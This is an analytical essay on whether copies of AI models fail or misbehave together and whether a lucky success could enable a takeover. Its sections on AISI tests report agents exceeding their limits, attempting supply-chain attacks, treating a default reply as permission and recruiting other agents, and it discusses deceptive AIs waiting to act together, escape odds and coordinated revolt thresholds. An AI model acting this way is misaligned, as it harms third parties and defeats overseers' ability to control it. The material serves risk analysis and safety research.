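Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Two unrelated models each have a 90% chance of answering any easy question correctly and a 10% chance of answering any hard one correctly. Their errors have a correlation of 0.64 across the whole test, but zero within either half. A researcher who accounts only for overall accuracy would report a strong monoculture, while one who also accounts for question difficulty would report none.

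Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

But the method estimates difficulty from the models' own results, which can hide the shared errors it is meant to detect. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that fall into it look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. The models' errors appeared almost uncorrelated until they added other companies' models, which got some of the supposedly hard questions right. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, and conclude that the Helm data alone cannot show whether its models are a monoculture.

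Kohli's study partly avoids this circularity because it measures an item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it. The nine models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Difficulty for people explained only 7% of that gap, or 14% with a finer measure. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. The two studies are compatible if the questions that are hard for one model are also hard for the others, but differ from those that are hard for people.

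The dispute over baselines matters less for the argument from many attempts than for predicting whether a new kind of model would succeed. If a decisive act is too hard for every current model, they will all fail at it, whether because they share a blind spot or because the act itself is difficult. A forecaster who doesn't know how hard the act is should count both causes. A new kind of model might lack the blind spot but would still face the difficulty.

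The choice of questions is a more serious problem. In the example, the correlation is 0.64 only because the test mixes easy and hard questions in equal numbers. No exam is a representative sample of decisive acts, so the correlation on an exam can't be assumed to equal the correlation on those acts.

### When success is rare

Most of these correlations come from questions that models answer correctly more often than not. The same correlation would mean something quite different for an act with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. If two models each had that chance and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.4, a success by one would raise the other's chance to about 40%. An increase that large is plausible if the main uncertainty is whether current models can do the act at all. But if success takes a rare stroke of luck, another model would be unlikely to have the same luck, so the correlation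 would be close to zero even between models that share many weaknesses.

Researchers could find out which is closer to the truth by running many different models thousands of times each on tasks the models almost never solve, and checking whether the rare successes fall on the same tasks. The studies described here ran many models only a few times each. Brown and colleagues made many attempts with each model but measured each one separately.

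Length matters too, and nearly all of these studies scored short answers. A long act has more steps at which a shared weakness could stop every model. If each of 20 steps independently had a 5% chance of defeating every model, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. But a long act may also offer several routes to the same end, and an agent that can look things up or test its work might get past a weakness that would ruin a single answer.

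Evidence on larger models is also limited. Begin and colleagues mainly used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and *Shared Item-Level Error* also used small models. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models from different developers will be more alike. Copies of a single model may not follow this trend, since the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model had a slightly lower correlation between copies than the 8-billion one, both before and after preference training.

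## Evidence on whether copies of one model misbehave together

Shared errors affect whether attempts succeed, but this kind of danger arises only when some instance tries. Two copies might be equally able to steal a password while only one has a prompt that leads it to do so. How many instances try, and whether they try at the same time, depends on how similarly they behave.

### Why the AIs of one period might be equally aligned

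In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the advanced AIs of any one period would probably all be aligned, or all misaligned, to about the same degree. (An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals that people intended it to have.) His argument is mostly economic. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so its developer can afford to run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to pay for access than to train a rival. Those that do train a rival will probably copy a proven method, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use the first advanced AI to build its successors, which may then inherit its alignment or misalignment. Less careful groups will eventually be able to afford a similar model, but by then the leading models will be far ahead.

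If this is right, people could not rely on aligned AIs to restrain misaligned ones, because the two would rarely exist at the same time. People might also get no warning. A deceptive AI might act early, despite poor odds of success, if developers were about to replace it with an AI that had different goals. But if the replacement would have much the same goals, the deceptive AI would lose little by waiting, and all the deceptive AIs could hold back until they could act together.

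One critic of Hubinger's argument replied that AIs will share algorithms but not the data that developers use to adapt them to particular jobs, and that alignment depends heavily on this data. Hubinger answered that once a model is general enough, adapting it only directs it to a task it can already do, without changing whether it is aligned. Another critic suggested that a second developer might copy whatever makes the first model useful but put less effort into alignment, which would produce a mix of aligned and misaligned AIs. Hubinger thought that copying the alignment method as well would be the easiest and most cautious choice.

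Hubinger also expected separate training runs to produce similar misaligned goals, because the training process favours certain simple substitutes for what people want. The grammar experiments by Zhao, Qin and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because most of their larger models learned one rule but some learned the other, depending only on the random seed. However, the models were all tiny, and a grammatical rule is very different from a goal. The result also doesn't apply to copies of one model, which all come from the same training run.

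The longest dispute was about whether there would be warnings. One critic expected them by default, since people deceive each other all the time without being able to take over the world. This critic put the chance of an incident damaging enough to be huge news at 60%, and the chance of a failed takeover attempt at 20%. Both figures assume that AI abilities grow without sudden jumps and that nobody has solved the problem beforehand. Another participant compared the situation to a mutiny. Sailors planning one keep quiet until they have enough support, so the captain may see no sign of it even though discontent has grown gradually.

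### Why failures might come at the same moment

Equal alignment doesn't by itself explain why AIs would act at the same time. In his 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano offers an explanation that doesn't require them to agree beforehand. He imagines a world in which AIs run factories and data centres, write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AIs. While a takeover is bound to fail, even a misaligned AI does best to behave, because the others would stop it or alert people. If the others were about to join in, nothing would deter it. There could therefore be two stable states, one in which every AI behaves and one in which none does, much as in a human revolt or coup.

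A war could move the world from the first state to the second by making it harder for people to notice and correct problems. A cascade could do the same if a few AIs misbehave and the resulting disorder leads more AIs to join because a takeover looks more likely to succeed. Christiano adds that the first state becomes less stable as a joint takeover becomes easier, since fewer defectors are then needed to prompt the rest to join.

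Such a change could be abrupt. Suppose a thousand copies of one model will all join a revolt if at least ten of them stray independently.

| Chance that a copy strays by itself | Average number of strays | Chance of a revolt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.3% | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 54% |

If the average rose from one stray copy to three, observers would see only a slight deterioration, but the chance of a revolt would grow about ten thousandfold. The jump is sharp because every copy has the same threshold for joining. If thresholds varied, as they might among different models, a revolt could start with fewer stray copies but might also stall partway.

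Christiano puts the likelihood of such outcomes at "tens of percent" and expects people to see strange behaviour first, such as an AI disabling the server it runs on. He considers it unclear whether training AIs against every failure developers catch would teach them to behave well or to misbehave only when nobody can correct them.

The argument also assumes that an AI can judge what the others will do. Copies of one model can do this more easily, because each can use its own inclinations as a guide to the rest. But a copy cannot see the other copies' prompts, which can greatly change what they do.

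### Two sources of variation

Differences in context (an instance's prompt and history) and random word choice have very different effects on whether copies misbehave together.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its runs. It might have a 1% chance of misbehaving in every context, or it might always misbehave in one context out of a hundred and never in the others. A test that runs the model once in each of many contexts would find a rate of about 1% either way. But if a company ran 10,000 copies in a single context, about 100 would misbehave in the first case, and either none or all 10,000 would in the second.

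To tell these cases apart, researchers have to run the model many times in the same context, or work out from its internal probabilities what would happen if they did.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to predict what a model will do after release. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users send billions. The paper's four-step method estimates how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set, even if no test query has produced the behaviour.

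1. *Measure the risk of each test query.* The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. Researchers can estimate it by running the query repeatedly. If they are looking for one particular answer, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.
2. *Rank the queries.* The riskiest of 100 queries gives a rough idea of the level that one query in 100 exceeds, and the riskiest of 1,000 does the same for one in 1,000.
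3. *Fit a trend to the ten riskiest.* If Q(*n*) is the level that one query in *n* exceeds, the method assumes that −ln Q(*n*) shrinks as a power of *n*. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect this, and the measured probabilities often followed it.
4. *Extend the trend* to the number of queries expected after release.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000. The negative logarithm of the probability has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.6%, the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%, and the riskiest of a million about 5%.

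The same forecast can be used in the formula for systems that differ in ability to calculate the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the behaviour.

To check the method, they generated up to 100,000 queries, used 100 to 1,000 of them for the forecast, and compared the result with the riskiest of another 10,000 to 90,000. On requests for dangerous information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This figure rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test queries instead of the riskiest ten. But some errors were very large, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about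 50.

### Power-seeking answers

A second set of experiments bears more directly on whether instances would try to gain power. Jones and colleagues wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and education. None of the prompts included a request to misbehave. Under these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 questions that each offered two courses of action. Of these, 41 were about gaining power, 33 about avoiding shutdown, and 33 about moving the model's weights or important information elsewhere. In one question, a government agency wants help, and the model can either analyse data for existing policies or create new policies that reshape how the agency governs.

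The reported accuracy figures combine all three kinds of question. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. In the harder cases, where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. Forecasts of how often a system prompt would make the misaligned answer more likely than the other were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets reduced the factor of 11 to about 3.

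Choosing an ambitious option on a questionnaire is very weak evidence that a model would pursue power as an agent. The experiments also drew test queries and later queries from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask, and some adapt their requests to get round refusals. The forecasts extended to at most a thousand times the size of the test set, so applying them to billions of queries assumes the trend continues much further than anyone has checked.

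A forecast about system prompts is also not a forecast about instances, because one company may run thousands of instances with the same prompt.

### Cheaper estimates of rare responses

Measuring the probability of a very rare response by brute force takes a great many runs. If a response has a 1-in-10,000 chance of appearing, 500 runs will miss it 95% of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of runs needed with a standard statistical technique called importance sampling. They first adjust the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then weight each response by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the adjusted model. A response that is a thousand times more likely from the adjusted model counts as one thousandth each time it appears.

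In tests on small open models, the method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. About 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for two failings that harmless questions can trigger: flattering the user and making up facts.

Angell and colleagues also show that a single response can be very misleading. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a model with safety training. When it always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it chose words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

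The wording of a request had an even more striking effect. The researchers had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. The new versions generally meant the same thing, but they often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The most effective rewording of one request raised the probability for Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Two copies of the same model could therefore differ in their tendency to misbehave by a factor of about 200,000 because their users phrased one request differently.

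The study then used estimates from 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst of the other 70%, with good results. But the split was random, so versions of the same requests appeared in both groups, which made prediction easier than it would be for new kinds of request. The method also requires access to the model's weights. The experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours.

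### What agents did in simulations

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's tests of such agents. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The testers gave models a difficult hacking exercise with a specified target, and made it look as though earlier attempts had failed and the internet was accessible. Another AI simulated everything outside the model, so the agents could not reach any real system.

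GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.5 never did, though the testers gave it fewer scenarios. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking by GPT-6 Astra, so its rate measures how often the model tried, not how often the public would see it happen.

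GPT-6 Astra carried out full attacks in 26 of 50 runs (52%) on the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early testing. The testers then added a sentence telling the model that everything they had not expressly listed was off limits. With the same weights, it carried out full attacks in 4 of 49 runs (8%) on the same scenarios.

The testers ran each scenario five times, and the 26 attacks in 50 runs could have come about in different ways. Every scenario might have had about an even chance of producing an attack, in which case a thousand copies working on one of them would include about 500 attackers. Or about half the scenarios might have produced an attack every time and the rest never, in which case either all thousand copies would attack or none would.

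The copies also shared a source of confusion. In these ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated instruction to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. This reply is the default in a widely used testing tool, so many agents could receive it and misread it in the same way.

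The rates could overstate real misbehaviour, since Souly and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes misbehaved because it had recognised the simulation. They could also understate it, since some runs ended while the model was still stuck at an early stage of an attack. OpenAI reports that in its tests GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The two findings are compatible if the newer model behaves better on most tasks but worse on very hard ones that seem to have no permitted solution.

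### What agents did on the live internet

Similar behaviour had already occurred outside a simulation. In July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents with real internet access took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a hacking exercise. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, again with the developers' filters off, and found such actions in 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

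| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Most copies of Mythos 5 stayed within bounds, even though all the copies had the same weights and were working on closely related tasks. Their instructions may explain part of the difference. In some runs, a configuration mistake led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise by permitted means. But other agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed.

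AISI concludes that the agents acted as they did to complete the exercise. The incident is therefore evidence that instances will sometimes exceed their limits to complete an assigned task. It isn't evidence that they seek power for its own sake, and none of the agents attempted a decisive act. But an instance could in principle attempt one if its task seemed to require it.

### How one agent's misbehaviour can spread

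The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had prepared. Later agents found and used these. AISI traces most of the unsanctioned actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent. The 21% rate may therefore overstate how often an isolated copy would misbehave.

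Misbehaviour could spread through such links like a disease. Suppose each misbehaving agent leads *R* others to misbehave on average. If *R* is below 1, one misbehaving agent eventually results in an average of 1/(1 − *R*) misbehaving agents, including itself, which is two if *R* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the behaviour can spread through much of the population.

Contagion multiplies the number of attempts that follow the first stray, though it doesn't make that first stray more likely. Suppose a population produces one independent stray on average, *R* is 0.9, and every stray makes an attempt with a *p* of one in a thousand. The chance of at least one success is about 1%, compared with 0.1% without contagion. That chance could rise further if later agents built on the work of earlier ones, as they did in the AISI incident, because *p* would then increase with each attempt.

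Messages in ordinary language could also influence any model that reads them, so misbehavior might spread between models that come from different developers and have little in common. But people can often see the messages that other agents can find, so an agent that recruits others in public increases both the number of attempts and the chance that someone notices them.

### One stray instance, or many at once

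The same average rate of attempts can carry very different risks. Suppose that a million instances each have a one-in-a-million chance of attempting a decisive act in a given year, and that *p* is one in a thousand. The instances might make attempts independently, or they might all respond to a single trigger that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring.

| | Independent strays | One shared trigger |
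|---|---|---|
| Average number of attempts | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one instance tries | 63% | 1 in a million |
| Chance that 1,000 or more try | practically zero | 1 in a million |
| Chance of at least one success | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

If one instance could carry out the act alone, independent strays would be a thousand times more dangerous here, because a shared trigger produces far more attempts in one year than the few thousand that would be enough, and the extra attempts add almost no risk. If the act required a thousand instances working at once, only the shared trigger would pose much danger. The comparison also leaves out resistance from other copies. A single stray faces a million well-behaved copies, some of which may be monitoring it, whereas a shared trigger would make those monitors misbehave too.

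Measurements under ordinary conditions show that copies of one model behave differently enough for a few to misbehave while most do not, which counts against the strongest version of Hubinger's view. But copies often share a system prompt, a default message or a faulty instruction, so misbehaviour is likely to come in batches. If a thousand companies each ran a thousand instances with its own system prompt, and one prompt in 100,000 reliably caused misbehaviour, there would be about a 1% chance that some company had a thousand misbehaving instances.

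Developers can roughly estimate the risk from copies that misbehave on their own by testing, because the contexts that cause this resemble ones that already exist. Simultaneous misbehaviour by many copies is much harder to forecast. If the trigger were a real opportunity to take over, test queries would not contain it, and on Christiano's account the AIs would behave well until it arrived. A low rate of misbehaviour is therefore good evidence that copies rarely misbehave on their own, but weak evidence against a coordinated attempt. Developers could get better evidence by giving many copies the same convincing sign that others were about to defect and counting how many joined.

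## Arguments about whether a lucky success would be enough

An instance that strays by itself would usually be unlikely to succeed at a decisive act, so if it did succeed, it would probably have been lucky. People disagree about whether luck could be enough for such an act. A success is *lucky* here to the degree that the same system would be likely to fail if it tried again. An instance that succeeds when its chance of success, *p*, is one in a thousand has been extremely lucky, while one that succeeds when *p* is 95% has mostly been competent.

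How lucky a success was depends on what can vary between attempts. Suppose one company network in a thousand has a forgotten back door, and an AI with no other way in picks a network at random and happens to choose that one. It would succeed every time it attacked the same network, but only about one time in a thousand if it picked a new network at random for each attempt. The second rate is the relevant one for the argument from many attempts, because different instances face different networks, prompts and guards. Luck therefore includes anything that varies between attempts, whether inside the model or outside it.

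### The case that luck is enough

The simplest argument is that an irreversible act has to work only once. In the discussion of *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a 2026 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, one participant describes a "critical try" as one that is itself likely to prevent further attempts. The participant was thinking of people launching a superintelligent AI, but a successful decisive act by an AI would also leave people no second chance, even if the AI would have failed in the next 999 attempts.

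*Can the AI afford to wait* discusses the "minimum viable takeover AI", the least capable AI that could manage a takeover. The author suspects that it might be well below human level at many mental tasks and far above it at others, with many of the bugs that language models have now. It would need enough understanding and agency to realise that a takeover would serve its goal, and enough confidence of success to try. An AI might meet one of these requirements long before the other, so the author considers it unsafe to assume that the first dangerous AI will only just meet either.

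If luck can make up for missing skill, the minimum also depends on the number of attempts. In the 20-step example, an AI needs a 97% success rate per step to have an even chance of succeeding in a single attempt. With a thousand independent attempts, it needs only 70% per step for an even chance of at least one success, and with a million, only 49%. An AI that fails at half of its steps would look harmless in any test that a developer could practically run.

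### The case that luck would run out

Sceptics answer that taking power requires a long series of actions against people who adapt. One of them, a computational physicist, points out that even a scenario Yudkowsky offered as a lower bound has four or five extremely difficult steps, including the invention of microscopic factories. The physicist expects some steps to require experiments, because nobody can calculate exactly how a new mixture of proteins will behave. Experiments take time, go wrong and give people a chance to notice. The physicist also expects AIs to have serious flaws outside their everyday work, much as Bobby Fischer believed conspiracy theories that never hurt his chess. One reply is that developers will want AIs that can plan strategy, secure computers and run large organisations, and those skills have far more in common with taking power than chess does.

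People can greatly reduce the chance of a takeover by responding to attempts while they are underway. Suppose a takeover has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success. A thousand independent attempts would then have a 62% chance of producing at least one success. If people noticed every attempt after its fifth step, and their response cut the chance of success at each remaining step to 10%, the chance of at least one success would fall to 0.03%.

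An AI that seizes power also has to hold it. If it faced one serious attempt to remove it each year and had an even chance of surviving each one, only about one seizure in a thousand would last ten years. But an AI in power might control more computers and weapons every year, while its opponents controlled fewer. If its risk of losing power halved each year, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on, 29% of seizures would last forever. So the argument that an AI would have to keep being lucky is strong only if early success doesn't make the later steps much easier.

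Luck at one step can also carry over to the rest. Suppose the AI in the ten-step example has a 1% chance of finding an administrator's password at the start, and that the password raises its chance at every step from 50% to 95%. Its chance of completing all ten steps then rises from 0.1% to 0.7%, and about six out of every seven successes involve the password. In those cases, an observer would see the AI succeed at ten steps in a row, although it needed only one big stroke of luck.

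The physicist also describes a future in which each AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of being capable of world domination, so nearly all rebellions fail and alert people. Copies of one model have the same ability, so the chance that at least one AI is capable depends on the number of models. A hundred models would have only about one chance in ten million of including a capable one, whereas a billion AIs with independent abilities would have a 63% chance. These numbers strongly support the sceptic, but they depend on the one-in-a-billion figure, which is only an illustration.

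### Worlds where takeover is easy and worlds where it is hard

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for catastrophe relies heavily on the assumption that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, by a wide variety of methods. If so, a single AI could succeed through competence, and the argument from many attempts would add little. Blocking particular methods wouldn't help much. An AI with ten methods that each work half the time would still have a 50% chance if people blocked nine of them.

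If takeover is hard, the AI may depend on a few specific methods, such as hacking data centres or lying to people. Carlsmith thinks that even fairly crude training against such behaviour might then be enough to deter it. The AI would also have to consider how bad failure would be and how well it could do without a takeover. These factors matter much less to an AI that is practically certain to succeed.

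Luck matters mainly in the hard world, where a large number of attempts removes part of the advantage that Carlsmith describes. People would have to block every method that any instance might stumble on, and crude training would have to work in all but a few instances.

### Single events and campaigns

Whether an AI would have to be lucky more than once depends on the kind of act. In the debate about *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, one participant compares ordinary policing with the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France built against Germany before the Second World War. A city survives a burglary and its police can try something different next time, but France fell when the Maginot Line failed. Another participant replies that the attacker in a war also has only one try, and that Germany's succeeded. Having a single try doesn't in itself favour either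 side.

A third participant suggests looking at speed, because people lose control of a system when it goes off course faster than they can correct it. The operators of the Viking lander on Mars lost it as soon as they lost their only means of correcting it. The later Mars Observer probe failed slowly, as vapour built up over 11 months without any sensor detecting it. France had expected the German army to advance more slowly, and its own forces to mobilise faster, than they did.

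By this standard, an act is a single event if it ends before people can respond, however many steps it contains, and a campaign if they can respond partway through. Taking over a set of computer networks might be an event if it took an hour and a campaign if it took a month. A slow act can also be a single event if nobody notices it until the end.

Releasing a virus only has to succeed once, since nobody can recall it. But an irreversible event doesn't necessarily give anyone power. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 forum post, and governments stayed in charge throughout. An AI that did comparable damage by luck would still need electricity, new chips and repairs, which people currently supply. To rule, it would have to keep power stations and factories running for years despite resistance, and it's hard to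 see how luck alone could do that.

Luck could more plausibly provide the opportunity for an AI that was competent enough to carry out the rest of a takeover. Suppose an AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping unnoticed and, once out, an even chance of completing a takeover. A thousand independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. The total would be the same if the two probabilities were swapped, but then about 500 instances would escape and fail in the outside world, where people would probably notice. If escaping is the unlikely step, people might see only failed escapes, which are easier to dismiss.

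Campaigns can also succeed on the first try without much luck. Carlsmith's example in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* is the moon landing, which worked because engineers had learned enough in lower-stakes conditions that resembled the real mission. An AI could prepare the same way for any stage it can rehearse.

### Whether an AI would take long odds

These arguments matter only if an instance with poor odds actually tries. In the forum discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) looked for events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant sceptics. A failed takeover would presumably do that, but Kokotajlo did not find one very plausible. He argued that very few levels of ability lie between an AI too weak to scare anyone and one too strong to fail, and that an AI in that range would probably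 know it was not yet strong enough and wait. The most plausible exception was an AI with little to gain from waiting, which would try to escape and conquer despite knowing that it had only a 1% chance, and would get part of the way. Kokotajlo gave something like this a probability of about 5%.

One respondent questions the narrow range by asking whether it exists for humans, since a person who could never take over a country can still kill many people. The respondent expects many smaller failures that look like malice, such as AI employees embezzling money and AI soldiers deserting. Another respondent imagines an AI that tries to take over the world without realising that people could shut it down by unplugging a certain machine. Every copy of the model would share this flaw, so extra attempts would help only if one of the plans happened to avoid it.

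How long the odds can be before an AI declines depends on what it has to lose. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, proposes paying AIs so that they do have something to lose. The cost depends on their attitude to risk. A *risk-neutral* AI values resources in direct proportion to their amount, so if it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. A *risk-averse* AI values each extra dollar less than the one before. The paper recommends training AIs to approximate a formula of this kind:

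Value of *w* dollars = 1 − e<sup>−0.01*w*</sup>

This gives $100 a value of 0.63 and any vast fortune a value of almost 1, so a 50% chance of the universe is worth 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise, an offer of $394 is worth slightly more than 0.5. Spread over time, $394 is about 10 cents a day. The paper concedes that such an AI may seem silly, but argues that its preferences are consistent and that it would have no reason to abandon them.

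The payment can be even smaller when a takeover is less likely to succeed. If the chance of success is one in a thousand and the AI's trust in people is again 51%, the same formula gives a single payment of 20 cents, while a risk-neutral AI would want about 0.2% of the universe. Some payment is still essential, because an AI that expects nothing from cooperating and would be no worse off if it failed will take a one-in-a-thousand chance, however risk-averse it is.

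Large numbers of copies create a further difficulty. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that copies following this formula would not jointly accept a set of independent gambles that each of them would refuse alone. But whether people keep their promise to one copy is not independent of whether they keep it to the others. Suppose a thousand copies value each other's winnings as much as their own, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over. If they all rebel, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If they all cooperate, there is a 51% chance that people pay every copy and a 49% chance that they pay none. Rebelling together is the better choice, even though any one copy acting alone would have settled for 20 cents. For the deal to work again, people would have to convince the copies that the chance of being paid is above 63%.

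The proposal also wouldn't restrain an AI that was nearly certain of winning, as the paper acknowledges. No one can safely test whether risk aversion learned on small gambles would persist when an AI had a real chance of world domination. In early experiments with language models, this risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly to hypothetical gambles with astronomical stakes.

An AI might also attack with little chance of success because it overestimates its chances. A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* thinks premature attacks are extremely likely if the usual assumptions behind predictions of doom hold, mostly because of overconfidence. Suppose that each of a thousand instances has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success but will try only if it believes its chance is at least 50%. Suppose also that their estimates form a bell curve around the true chance on a logarithmic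 scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. On average, three or four instances would overestimate their chances by a factor of 500 or more, and try. The chance that one of them succeeded would be about 0.35%, compared with 63% if all thousand tried. So caution among AIs greatly lowers the risk even when their judgement is poor, as long as they don't all make the same mistake.

### Whether failed gambles would warn people

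If AIs took gambles with a 1% chance of success one after another, there would be a 90% chance of at least ten failures before the first success. With a 0.1% chance of success, that would rise to 99%. The physicist's optimism rests largely on these early failures, since each would bring more monitoring, regulation and safety research. If these measures raised the difficulty of a takeover faster than AIs improved, no AI would ever catch up. In the stopping formula, the hope is that *d*, the chance that a failure ends the series, is much larger than *p*.

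*Warning shots for AI existential risk* is far less hopeful. It calls for an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI and argues against waiting for a warning. According to the post, a warning works only if the event happens early enough and is vivid, sudden and unexpected. People then have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, rather than buying more AI for defence, and somebody has to have a policy ready. The post applies most of these tests to pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks, finds problems with each, and concludes that quite plausibly no warning will produce an adequate response.

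It lists an AI caught copying itself out of a laboratory, but does not assess that case. Blame would probably be easier to assign than for a pandemic, because investigators would have computer records, whereas they still dispute where COVID-19 came from. But the event might be less vivid. A cyberattack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and made little lasting impression on people outside the security field. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline never reached the pipeline's controls, but it led to fuel shortages across the southeastern United States and White House involvement. A feeble takeover attempt that engineers stopped inside a data centre would be more like the Ukrainian attack, however alarming the technical details were.

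Responses to warnings could also change which AIs remain. The writer who expected AI soldiers to desert thinks people will probably gradually eliminate other kinds of failure until only patient treachery remains. Whether the earlier incidents count as warnings depends on how far people are willing to generalise from them. A developer that simply trained its models not to take gambles with a 1% chance of success would have fewer incidents, but no evidence about what the models would do with a 90% chance.

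### What a success reveals about skill

If one AI achieved something remarkable but short of a decisive act, most observers would assume it was the most capable AI. The management researchers Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that this kind of assumption can be wrong, because the most extreme performers can be less skilled on average than those just below them.

*A normative theory of luck* (2023) traces the idea partly to a 1991 model by James March. In that model, when very many competitors take part, the winner is likely to be the one whose results vary most, whatever its average. Denrell and Liu added the possibility that success leads to more success, as when a song becomes more popular because it is already popular. Denrell explains that an extreme result then indicates a strong rich-get-richer process more than exceptional ability. In a study of 8,297 acts in the American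 music charts, those that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak no higher than about 40 to 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 were the most likely to do well next time.

The same thing can happen without any feedback. Suppose 900 steady systems average 60 points on a task with a standard deviation of 5, and 100 erratic ones average 50 with a standard deviation of 15. Each system makes one attempt, and its skill is its long-run average score.

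| Score on one attempt | Expected number of steady systems | Expected number of erratic systems | Average skill of those in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 450 | 75 | 58.6 |
| 60 to 70 | 430 | 16 | 59.6 |
| 70 to 75 | 19 | 4.3 | 58.2 |
| 75 to 80 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 53.2 |
| Above 80 | 0.03 | 2.3 | 50.1 |

A higher score indicates more skill up to 70 points, but less skill beyond that. Nearly every system that scores above 80 is erratic and has only a 2.3% chance of doing so again. If a decisive act required a single score above 80, there would be a 90% chance that at least one erratic system managed it and about a 3% chance that a steady one did. Someone who judged the danger by average scores would focus on the steady systems, even though the erratic ones are far more likely to produce the required score.

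The result reverses if the act is a campaign that requires ten scores above 60 in a row, with fresh luck each time. A steady system manages that about once in a thousand tries, so the 900 steady systems have a 59% chance of at least one success. For the hundred erratic systems, the chance is about 0.01%. Denrell and Liu make the general point in their abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, that higher performance indicates higher ability only in some cases, depending on whether skill can achieve the extreme result or luck is needed.

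Even a long run of successes doesn't prove skill, however. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that when a contest eliminates the weakest performers each round, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall. This can happen if luck carries over from one round to the next and is occasionally very large, like the stolen password in the ten-step example.

Investigators could separate luck from skill by recreating the conditions of the success and running the same system many times. If it nearly always failed, shutting down the one instance that succeeded would barely reduce the risk, because every other copy of the model would have the same small chance of succeeding.
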